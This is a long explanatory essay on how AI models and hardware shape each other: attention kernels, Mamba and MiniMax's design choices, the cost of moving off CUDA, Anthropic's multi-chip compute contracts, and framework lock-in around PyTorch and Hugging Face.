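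FlashAttention succeeded entirely because it fit the hardware, since it computes the same function as standard attention. Any rival to attention then had to beat a version that experts had tuned closely to the chip, and they have kept tuning it. FlashAttention-2, from 2023, reached only about 35 percent of the H100's peak throughput, while a later version rewritten for that chip reached about 75 percent.

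### Mamba and its redesign

The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent models avoid this by keeping a state, a fixed-size summary that they update with each token. Older recurrent networks had to process a training text in order, which left most of a GPU idle. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. This parallel design is also part of why transformers have to write out long reasoning as tokens.

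Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) made recurrence competitive again. In simplified form, it updates its state h and produces an output y as follows:

h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t)

y(t) = C(t) · h(t)

Here x is the input, and a, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can vary what it keeps and what it discards at each step. In the original Mamba, every entry of the state had its own fading rate a. Gu and Dao found a way to compute the steps partly in parallel and kept the state in fast memory, but the calculation could not use the matrix units.

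Mamba-2 (2024) gives all the entries of a state the same fading rate. This looks like a small change, but it allows a different way of computing the output. For the third token, substituting the first equation into the second gives:

y(3) = (C(3)·B(3)) x(3) + a(3) (C(3)·B(2)) x(2) + a(3) a(2) (C(3)·B(1)) x(1)

This is attention without the softmax. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, and older tokens get less weight. A kernel can now cut the text into chunks, compute each chunk as matrix products, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu reported that this method ran two to eight times faster than the original, which let them use a state several times larger.

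The designers accepted a less flexible rule for forgetting in that redesign because it suited the hardware's matrix units, and the larger state made up for the lost flexibility. Developers of large models have mostly combined such layers with attention instead of using them alone. Hardware doesn't explain that choice. The more likely reason is quality, because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text, and attention can look the details up.

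### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has tried both approaches at scale and written about the results. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model, from January 2025, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer with a fixed fading rate. In October 2025 it released M2, a model with 230 billion parameters and full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) answered the obvious question in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

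MiniMax's first concern was quality. The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer to one lookup determines what to look up next. MiniMax designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But the company didn't know whether those tests would predict performance in a larger model, and finding out would have taken a lot of computation.

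The software was also less mature. In theory, linear attention (the family that includes Lightning) needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but memory speed limited many versions even during training. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax still had to work out how to reuse saved computation between requests that begin with the same text. It expected to be able to solve all of these problems.

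*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) tests another design that needs less computation, in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. On a test of finding common words in a text of 32,000 tokens, the windowed model and the full-attention model both scored 99. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the windowed model 72. After further training for practical tasks, the windowed model was better at some and worse at others, including fixing real software bugs (50.2 against 54.7).

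The chip's limitations do not explain that fall from 90 to 72, so quality looks like the main reason for M2's design. But MiniMax converted models that had already trained with full attention, and it found that the parts that retrieve earlier text had formed early and barely changed afterwards. A model's training can therefore be path dependent, and the experiment may partly have measured how hard it is to convert a model late. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention. Xiaomi credits a learned setting that lets a layer attend to almost nothing when nothing is relevant. MiniMax had said that its own problem was unrelated to this mechanism.

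Theory gives MiniMax some support. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to follow chains of lookups, a kind of hybrid block with one attention layer among recurrent ones needs capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. Letting the block search its memory several times removes this limit for chains of matching length, without raising the order of computational complexity. The weakness is therefore specific to some hybrid designs.

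### Hybrids and sparse attention

Many readers took MiniMax's M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), whose author's team builds hybrid models, objected that MiniMax had never claimed this. Other companies have released hybrids too. Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which came out about half a year before M2, combines Mamba layers with attention, and Alibaba's Qwen group has released models that mix linear and full attention.

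Much of the appeal of hybrid models is that they need less memory. MiniMax's researchers have described a test model with 41 layers, each of which stores four keys and four values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes a number, that comes to 84,000 bytes per token, or 84 GB for a text of a million tokens, so a single user would need more memory than an H100 has. If three layers in four kept only a fixed-size state, the total would fall to about 21 GB. A future chip with more memory would make this saving less urgent, so much of the interest in hybrids comes from the limits of current hardware. Developers keep some full attention to preserve quality.

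In June 2026 MiniMax itself went back to a less compute-intensive design for its M3 model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that first scores all earlier tokens with a small calculation. It groups the tokens into blocks of 128, ranks the blocks by their highest-scoring token, and keeps 16, always including the most recent. Ordinary softmax attention then runs on those 2,048 tokens. The team kept softmax so that it could reuse as much existing hardware and software as possible.

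The order of the calculation matters almost as much as its size. If the kernel takes one query at a time and fetches its blocks, it does about 16 operations per byte in this model, which the roofline formula puts at about 5 percent of an H100's peak. If it takes one block at a time and gathers every query that uses it, it does about 85 operations per byte, or about 29 percent of peak. Lai and colleagues use the second order. For a million-token text, their method needs 28.4 times less attention arithmetic than full attention, but processing the text is only 14.2 times faster and generating output 7.6 times faster, because selecting and gathering also take time.

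Skipping work helps only when the remaining work comes in large, regular pieces. *CompactAttention* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other methods that skip part of the attention computation. Skipping 90 percent of the work should make attention ten times faster, and kernels get much closer to that speedup when they process 64,000 queries together than when they process 1,024.

Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion parameters and found little overall difference in quality from full attention. For example, the scores were 67.2 against 67.0 on a general knowledge test and 66.6 against 67.7 on a reasoning test. These are MiniMax's own results, and similar benchmarks had misled the company before, when its earlier hybrid seemed as good as full attention until the model grew.

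A laboratory that trains a model from scratch has no old weights to protect, so its choice of design can help test for lock-in. Several such laboratories have chosen something other than full attention, so full attention is not strongly locked in. But all these designs are built from matrix multiplications that run on GPUs, so if chips have locked in anything, it is matrix multiplication.

### How models change the chips

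Models also influence chip design, most visibly in number formats. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding, so Google gave its TPUs a 16-bit format, bfloat16, that keeps the range of a 32-bit number but drops most of its precision. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) cites bfloat16 as a case of hardware and machine learning software developing together. Halving the size of each number also doubles the operations per byte. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, support 8-bit and 4-bit formats and run faster with each reduction in size.

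A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so small groups of numbers have to share a scaling factor, and Blackwell's circuits determine how those groups must be arranged in memory. Training uses the same array in two matrix multiplications that need different groupings, so it would normally have to convert and store the array twice. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids this by giving each run of 32 neighbouring tokens a single scaling factor. Chip makers added small formats to suit the models, and training methods now have to fit the details of those formats.

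Sparsity took a similar course. Pruning a network means setting its less important weights to zero, but a matrix unit gains nothing from scattered zeros because it multiplies the whole block anyway. Hooker noted in 2020 that chips of the time could not exploit such pruning, and thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations would. Nvidia's A100, released that year, could skip zeros only if at least two in every four weights were zero. This does little for people who cannot prune in that pattern, such as researchers who train weight-sparse transformers to make them easier to inspect. The form of sparsity that developers have widely adopted skips whole matrices instead. M2 has 256 small networks called experts in each layer and uses eight of them for any token, so each token uses only 9.8 billion of the model's 230 billion parameters.

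Speeding up the popular operation can also create new bottlenecks. For each pair of tokens, attention needs 512 operations on the matrix units and one exponential for the softmax. An H100 computes about 3.9 trillion exponentials a second, so they take roughly half as long as the matrix work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts Blackwell's matrix speed at about 2,250 trillion operations a second and reports that other units improved more slowly. If exponentials had not sped up at all, they would now take slightly longer than the matrix work. FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell, replaces some exponentials with a faster approximation. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) suggests a change to the chip's own memory, which would again favour attention if a later chip adopted it.

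### Chips for one kind of model, or for one model

Two start-ups have taken specialisation much further. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. The company claimed that eight of them could produce over 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's openly available Llama family, though this figure did not come from an independent test.

Taalas builds the weights of a single model into a chip's circuits. In February 2026 it presented a chip containing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The roofline formula shows where this speed could come from. The model's weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, so an H100 serving one user can read them at most about 209 times a second, which without shortcuts limits it to about 209 tokens a second. A chip with the weights in its circuits doesn't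 have to fetch them from memory. Taalas also stores the weights at much lower precision, which makes the chip smaller but somewhat reduces the quality of its output.

A model may go out of date before the chip built for it has paid for itself. Hooker cites figures of $30–80 million and two to three years for developing a new chip, and a rule of thumb that hardware makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years. MiniMax went from hybrid to full to sparse attention in about a year and a half. Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when Taalas presented its chip for the model. To shorten this delay, Taalas changes only two of the chip's metal layers for each new model, which it says takes about two months.

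Building a chip for a single model could work if the model is small and does one job for years, such as transcribing speech. It looks much less attractive for the strongest models, because their developers replace them every few months and still rely on programmable accelerators. A chip that runs any transformer is a smaller risk, but its buyers are still betting that it can run the next good design.

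## CUDA and the cost of moving to another chip

AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all make chips that multiply matrices quickly, so almost any current model could in principle run on them. But most developers outside Google started on Nvidia's GPUs, and to switch they have to replace the software that connects their models to the chip. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building that software, CUDA, and people who write about lock-in in AI usually mean the cost of replacing it. This cost seems to have fallen sharply for large laboratories in the past year, but some of them have also signed supply contracts that bind them well into the 2030s.

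### What CUDA consists of

CUDA refers both to a programming language and to everything Nvidia has built around it. The language is C++ with additions for running one function in thousands of threads at once. Nvidia's compiler turns this code into an intermediate form called PTX. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, then translates PTX into instructions for that particular GPU. A program can therefore run on a GPU released years after it was compiled, though usually not at the GPU's best speed.

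Most AI researchers don't write in this language. They call libraries of finished kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for other neural network operations. Another library, NCCL, moves data between GPUs. Profilers show how long each part of a program takes, so an engineer can see, for example, that a kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory. AMD's ROCm platform and Huawei's CANN platform have counterparts for most of these tools.

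| Job | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP | Ascend C |
| Finished kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen | CANN operator library |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL |
| Recording work for replay | CUDA Graphs | HIP Graphs | ACL Graph |

A rival chipmaker has to match only the parts of CUDA its customers use. For a customer who works entirely in PyTorch, it needs a fast kernel for each operation the model calls, a communication library, and a backend, the code that connects PyTorch to both. Its chips don't need to run CUDA code, and Google's TPUs never have. A customer with its own CUDA kernels also needs someone to translate or rewrite them. AMD designed HIP to look like CUDA for this reason, and its HIPify tool converts much of the code automatically.

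Code converted from CUDA can give correct results but run slowly. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel that shares its work among 32 threads may leave half of each AMD group idle. Engineers also write some of their fastest kernels partly in PTX, which has no direct equivalent on AMD's chips.

Moving to another chip is also harder because many programmers already know Nvidia's tools. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 counted more than 5.9 million developers using CUDA and its other software tools, up from 4.7 million a year earlier, though many of them work on graphics or scientific computing rather than AI. Nvidia's data-centre sales that year were $115.2 billion. AMD's were $12.6 billion in 2024, including ordinary server processors. A programmer who could write a kernel for only one of the two companies' chips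 therefore had a market at least nine times as large with Nvidia, and each new kernel gave buyers another reason to choose Nvidia.

This indirect network effect is weaker for a very large buyer, which can recover the cost of adapting a program from its own savings. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that AMD is to supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion. At that scale, a kernel that saves 1 percent is worth about $200 million. A university group with $2 million of the same chips would save $20,000, which would pay an engineer for only a short time.

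### Early measurements

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince et al., 2023) tested functions from the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX on both GPUs and TPUs. It found that a framework could lose more than 40 percent of its key functions when moved to other hardware. About four in five of the PyTorch functions it timed took more than ten times as long on a TPU as on a GPU.

Those timings probably overstate the slowdown from moving a complete model. A TPU's compiler works best when it can combine a long series of operations, which it can't do when functions are tested one at a time. The missing functions were a more serious obstacle, because a model that needs even one of them won't run until somebody finds a substitute. Both results are for software from 2023, and Google in particular has changed its software a good deal since then.

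### Serving DeepSeek models on Huawei's chips

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, gives a more recent and much more detailed account of moving to another chip. Chinese developers have a particular reason to switch, since US export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy. Yu served two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a single machine with 16 Huawei Ascend 910 accelerators.

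The first version used 8-bit weights and took up about 300 GB. It scored 20 other models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts per model. The second version added a component for reading images and kept its weights at 16 bits, which brought it to about 540 GB.

Both ran on Huawei's adaptation of the vLLM serving engine, and Yu had to patch its source code in twelve places. Some faults stopped the engine from starting, and others appeared later. For instance, the engine reserved memory for one part of the attention calculation only if the model was labelled text-only, so the image model started normally and then crashed on its first real request.

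One fault produced wrong output with no error message. The engine could split each layer across at most eight chips, so to use all 16, Yu put the first part of the image model on one group of eight and the rest on another. The model passes several parallel streams of activations from layer to layer, but at the boundary between the two groups, the engine merged the streams and copied the result, which made them all identical halfway through the model. With a similar fault, the judge model might have kept producing plausible but wrong safety scores.

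Yu also gave up several features that make serving faster. The image model ran without two methods of sharing work among chips, and without recording the chips' work for replay. The safest setting for the judge disabled guessing tokens ahead. Under sustained load the chips sometimes raised memory errors that killed the server, so a separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. The judge's total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell at six or more, as requests piled up and some timed out.

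Both models eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 percent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures, and 48.0 percent on a harder version. These scores were at least as high as the model's scores in its original software.

Most of the failures came from combinations of features that worked separately. Five features that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, and a small community of users won't have tried most of them. Nvidia's users have already encountered many more. Arthur counted this kind of learning among the sources of increasing returns, and a rival cannot reproduce it by implementing CUDA's functions one by one.

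Yu concludes that the cost of such a move comes mainly from engineering effort rather than the price of the hardware. That may well be right, but Yu counted patches rather than working hours or money, and the study includes no controlled comparison with Nvidia's chips. Yu also picked models that put unusual strain on the software. Simpler models would probably have caused less trouble, and Huawei may since have fixed some of the faults.

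### Running PyTorch on TPUs and Trainium

Google and Amazon have tried to remove the framework as an obstacle to switching chips. PyTorch users originally ran programs on TPUs through an add-on, PyTorch/XLA, which collected a program's operations and compiled them together before running them. This suited programs that repeat exactly the same steps. But a change in input size could trigger a slow recompilation, and debugging was awkward because a line of code might not run when the programmer expected.

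Google's TorchTPU and Amazon's TorchNeuron let PyTorch treat each company's AI chip as an ordinary device. Operations can run one at a time, as they do on a GPU, and programmers can still have PyTorch compile the parts where speed matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, TPUs can now run PyTorch models natively, and Meta, where PyTorch began, uses them in production.

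Neither project converts hand-written CUDA kernels, so a team that depends on its own attention kernel still has to rewrite it in Google's kernel language (Pallas) or Amazon's (NKI). Triton, a kernel language created by Philippe Tillet, can produce code for both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs from the same source. But engineers still write many of the fastest kernels for one particular chip, as they did with the H100 version of FlashAttention. Native support may remove most of the work of moving for a user with ordinary PyTorch code, but a laboratory that has tuned its own kernels still has much of that work to do.

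### Kernels written by AI

AI systems are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check the results automatically. The system writes a kernel, compares its output with that of a slower version known to be correct, measures its speed, and tries again. In August 2025, AMD's researchers published GEAK, an AI agent for this task. According to Tom's Hardware, it got 19 of 30 kernels right and averaged 0.92 times the speed of versions written by experts. A model needs all of its kernels to work, so an engineer still had to finish the job. If each kernel has a 19 in 30 chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 1 percent.

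Fifteen months later, Anthropic claimed far more in a video for investors before its initial public offering (IPO). Tom Brown, a co-founder who runs the company's computing, said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's GPUs in three days with "basically no human intervention", and had ported or written almost all the kernels. He said such work used to take dozens of engineers several months.

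A footnote on the accompanying slide limits the claim to "prompt processing for one Anthropic model" on AMD's MI355X chips, "at a useful level of performance". Prompt processing is the first stage of a request. The second stage, generating the answer, usually needs different kernels. Anthropic did not say whether Mythos had handled that stage too, or how fast the model ran compared with Nvidia's chips. The speed matters because an AMD chip that ran Claude correctly but at a quarter of the speed would be a poor substitute.

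The comparison with human engineers is also loose. Anthropic based its estimate of six to 12 months on its past experience with new accelerators, and no team did the same job by hand. Anthropic already used Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which differ from Nvidia's GPUs more than AMD's do, so some of those earlier moves were probably harder. The company also had working kernels for three other kinds of chip, which Mythos could port and use as a reference for checking its output.

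Even with these reservations, the saving is probably large. If the whole job took ten times as long as the part Anthropic described, it would still take only a month. Anthropic had an interest in impressing investors, but misleading them carries legal risk, so the narrow footnote is more credible than the narration. The prospectus gives no number of days, only "a fraction of the time it once took". Tillet, who now works at OpenAI, gave a similar account at an AMD event in July 2026. He said that one engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's new Helios racks.

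Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the general argument in April 2026, seven months before the investor video. He said that Nvidia also used AI heavily to write kernels and that "nobody knows our architecture better than we do". He called Anthropic's use of other companies' chips "a unique instance, not a trend".

Huang is probably right that AI will make Nvidia's kernels faster too, so a gap in speed could persist. But cheaper kernels help the smaller platform more. In the earlier example, the developer needed 100,000 owners to justify spending $100,000 to adapt a program, and the rival computer had only 50,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the developer needs only 5,000 owners, so the rival gets the program. The leading platform gains less because developers were already writing for it.

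AI agents still need chips to test their code on. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found AMD's own developers constantly lacked GPUs for this kind of work. A company with a large installed base therefore keeps some advantage even when programming labour becomes cheap.

### Training and the network between chips

Anthropic's three-day claim concerns running a finished model, which accounts for only part of the company's computing. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research and development took most of the rest. That work also involves a good deal of running models, since some training methods have a model write many answers and then reward the better ones.

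Training needs more kernels than serving. To run a layer that computes Y = XW, where X is the input and W the weights, the chip does one matrix product. To train the layer, it needs two more, one to calculate how to change W and one to pass the error signal back to X. Other operations, such as attention, need their own backward kernels. A serving fault usually spoils the answers from one machine, which the operator can restart, but a subtle training error can corrupt weights that thousands of chips have spent weeks producing.

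Those chips also have to exchange data at every step, and Nvidia has an advantage here in hardware as well as software. Suppose eight chips each train a copy of a model with 3 billion parameters on different text. After each step, they average their proposed changes to the weights. Each chip's changes take up 6 GB at two bytes per number. In a standard method, n chips pass pieces of the data around a ring, and each chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times that amount, which is 10.5 GB with eight chips.

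Inside an Nvidia H100 server, the company's NVLink connections can carry 450 GB a second in each direction from each GPU, so the exchange takes at least 23 milliseconds. Over a 400-gigabit network card (50 GB a second), it takes 210 milliseconds. If the arithmetic for the step takes half a second, the slower connection could add about 40 percent to the training time, although good software avoids part of the delay by sending some results while the chip calculates others.

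Nvidia later extended NVLink from eight GPUs in a server to 72 in a rack. In 2020 it also bought Mellanox, a maker of fast network equipment, so it can sell a customer the chips, the connections and the library that uses them. A rival with an equally fast chip has to supply the rest or find partners who will. Google has done this, and trains its Gemini models on TPUs joined by its own network. AMD's Helios rack, which also holds 72 GPUs, is meant to provide the connections as well as the chips. Anthropic expects its first Helios racks in the first half of 2027.

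### Anthropic's four kinds of chip

Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and describes them to investors as "one fungible pool of compute". In October 2025, before Anthropic added AMD chips, each platform had its own specialised work, such as training, serving or research, according to Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that now assigns work to each chip, which Anthropic says took "years of significant investment to build".

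Anthropic's pool of different chips is strong evidence that a large laboratory can avoid depending on CUDA, but much weaker evidence that anyone else can. Anthropic paid the fixed cost of supporting each kind of chip once and spreads it over billions of dollars of computing. A small company or university group has to rely on whatever its framework and the chip's maker provide, and if a combination of features fails, it may be the first to find out. Companies that only send text to Claude over the internet don't have this problem, because Anthropic deals with the chips.

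If AI-written kernels become reliable and widely available, small users could gain the most, since they can't hire kernel engineers. They would still need someone to notice the kind of silent error Yu found.

### Contracts as another kind of lock-in

A laboratory that can move its software to other chips in three days may still have to pay for the old ones for years. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. About half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030, and much of the rest extends to 2045.

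Other totals in the press come from different stages of the same filing. Reuters took its figure of $518 billion from a confidential draft in September. The first public version, in October, left the total blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. MarketWatch therefore added up the separate deals and reached as much as $807 billion. An amendment on 2 November gave $895.4 billion.

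Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks that last version down by supplier. The table adds the main kind of chip each supplier provides. Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia's GPUs, so their rows may include those as well as their own chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Main chips | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | about $161 billion | TPUs | Only after a default |
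| Google | at least $121.3 billion | TPUs | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Trainium | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Nvidia | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia | 90 days' notice, from March |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Nvidia | Depends on Nscale finding finance |
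| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Nvidia | Possible for most of it, after a missed deadline |

The last two entries on leaving are as of 19 November, when the analyst Nick Patience reported that Nscale had not yet found its financing and that Anthropic could end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda. Patience judged these smaller suppliers the least secure. About $213.8 billion of the list's $895.4 billion total was subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers had not yet met.

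The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set a minimum that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the capacity idle. Mint's *Explained* describes how the Amazon minimum runs to April 2036, with Anthropic paying the difference if it spends less. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

Suppose a laboratory has committed to buying $10 billion of computing from one supplier, and a rival then offers the same computing for $6 billion. The rival's offer would have saved the laboratory $4 billion before it signed, but switching now would mean paying both suppliers, $16 billion in total. The laboratory should therefore stay, even if AI can port every kernel overnight. The $10 billion works like a sunk cost, although it hasn't been paid yet, because the laboratory owes it whatever it decides now.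 Unlike the advantage of a popular programming platform, this barrier has an end date and doesn't grow when other people buy the same chips.

Anthropic presumably knew this when it signed. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, which its filing describes as much more expensive than long contracts. A long commitment can be sensible because it makes supply cheaper and more certain, even if it later prevents the company from taking a better offer.

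The firmest of these commitments are mostly with Nvidia's competitors. Those with Broadcom, Google and Amazon total about $392 billion, and Anthropic can leave them only if something goes badly wrong. The three deals that it can leave most easily, or that may fall through, total about $206 billion and all rely on Nvidia's chips. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027 and that Broadcom's will exceed 70 percent by the end of the decade. By then, Anthropic may have escaped dependence on CUDA but become heavily committed to TPUs.

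CUDA's popularity still affects the price of Anthropic's data center commitments. Some lenders financing Anthropic's leased TPUs will want to rent or sell the chips to somebody else if Anthropic stops paying. A ratings analyst quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* considers this riskier than with Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use TPUs. Broadcom has therefore guaranteed part of one $63 billion deal. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion, the difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of the debt ($29 billion).

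Buildings and power supplies outlast the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. In Texas, Hut 8 is building a campus around Nvidia's chips for Lambda to use on Anthropic's behalf. Nvidia has also invested in Lambda and, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, holds the lease on the data centre. Hut 8 is building another site nearby for TPUs. Operators can refit a building for a different chip, but they may have to change the cooling and power equipment, and the next tenant still inherits the location and the electricity contract.

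These obligations also make it more expensive for a laboratory to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The $70.7 billion due over the following year is about $1.4 billion a week, and Anthropic would owe much of it even if it paused its largest training runs. But the contracts don't determine which models it trains, so during a pause it could use the same chips to serve customers or test its existing models.

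## Frameworks and shared code, and the security flaws they spread

A laboratory can take years to get out of a chip contract, but most AI researchers switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch in about two years. They did so even though network effects favoured TensorFlow, which Google had released in 2015 and which was the leading framework in early 2018. PyTorch, which Facebook's researchers released in early 2017, had fewer users, fewer tutorials and less shared code.

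### From TensorFlow to PyTorch

Horace He, who later worked on PyTorch at Meta, counted the papers that mentioned each framework at the main AI conferences and published the results in The Gradient in October 2019. The table shows four of these conferences: CVPR (computer vision), ACL (language), and ICLR and ICML (machine learning in general).

| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
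|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| ACL | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |

PyTorch's share of these papers at CVPR rose from 41 to 69 percent in one year. Newcomers may account for some of the rise, since TensorFlow's paper counts hardly fell, but existing users were also switching. AssemblyAI, a company that later tracked individual authors over the same period, found that 55 percent of those who used TensorFlow in 2018 had moved to PyTorch in 2019.

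Researchers had good reason to prefer PyTorch to early TensorFlow. In early TensorFlow, a programmer first described the whole computation and then handed it to a separate engine to run. Printing an intermediate value took extra work, and errors often appeared far from the line that caused them. PyTorch ran each line as Python reached it, so researchers could debug it like ordinary Python code.

Switching also took researchers little effort, because research code isn't used for long. Suppose that learning PyTorch takes two weeks and then saves a day a week. A researcher would recover that time after ten weeks, well within one project, and wouldn't have to convert the code for published papers. But a company with 40 TensorFlow models in daily use would have to convert and retest each one. If each took three weeks, the move would take 120 weeks of work, and the models would make the same predictions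 as before.

Production systems moved more slowly. TensorFlow had better tools for running models on servers and phones without Python, and in 2019 Horace He still counted slightly more job advertisements for TensorFlow (1,541) than for PyTorch (1,437). Companies could export a PyTorch model to ONNX, a common file format, and run it in other software, so they didn't have to use one framework for everything.

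Google unintentionally made it easier to leave TensorFlow. TensorFlow 2, released in September 2019, ran programs line by line, as PyTorch did, but many older programs had to be rewritten to take advantage of this, so staying also meant a lot of work for their owners. Many of Google's own researchers moved to JAX, a newer Google framework that the company uses to train its Gemini models.

### What holds PyTorch in place now

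PyTorch has since gained network effects of its own, many of them through the company Hugging Face. In October 2018 Google released BERT, an influential language model, as TensorFlow code. Within weeks Hugging Face published a PyTorch version, which grew into Transformers, a library with ready-made code for hundreds of model designs. Its users can download a model's weights with one line of code from the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models.

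For several years the library also supported TensorFlow and the JAX-based Flax. Version 5, which Hugging Face announced in December 2025, dropped both. A developer who wants people to use a new model now has a strong reason to supply PyTorch code. Eric Hartford, who makes the open model Dolphin, calls the library "the gatekeeper for model releases" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*).

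Other tools give developers more reason to use PyTorch. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) describes how the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now also looks after vLLM, a serving engine; DeepSpeed and Ray, which spread work over many machines; and Helion, a language for writing kernels. Most interpretability libraries also rely on PyTorch.

Lock-in to PyTorch can weaken lock-in to a chip. With three popular frameworks and four kinds of chip, engineers need twelve sets of connecting code, and a new chipmaker has to write three to serve everyone, instead of the one it would need if there were a single framework. This is why Google built TorchTPU. Simpson also reports that on vLLM, AMD's MI355X chips matched the throughput per chip of Nvidia's B300 for one large open model, Kimi K3. This is the foundation's own account and covers only one model,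 but the result would have been much harder to achieve if AMD had needed to support several frameworks equally well.

PyTorch's position is not obviously harmful either. JAX is a mature alternative, and well-funded laboratories use it. A small group that prefers JAX would have to give up many ready-made models to use it, but nobody has shown that the group would do better work if everyone moved to JAX.

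### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia counted more than 18 million users and 3 million models on the platform. Estrada (2026) put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of roughly $150 million, so Nvidia is paying far more for the company's position than for its current business.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, and US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for ...". Jensen Huang, who announced the deal, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, and the company's plans under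 his successor are less certain.

Much of what Hugging Face distributes would stay outside Nvidia's control. The Transformers library has an open licence, so anyone may copy it and develop it separately. People can also copy the model files. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes bloggers urging users to download them now, although Hugging Face says it isn't going anywhere. But a rival's copy of the Hub wouldn't include its 18 million users, and without them it would be worth much less to a model developer.

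Nvidia has promised that developers will be free to choose their chips and will not need Nvidia's to use the platform. The platform could still become biased towards Nvidia without the company breaking that promise, for instance if staff tested new models on Nvidia's chips first and AMD's later. Hartford expects something like this because of "the dynamics of ownership", and says that Hugging Face has so far leaned towards Nvidia only because most users have its chips.

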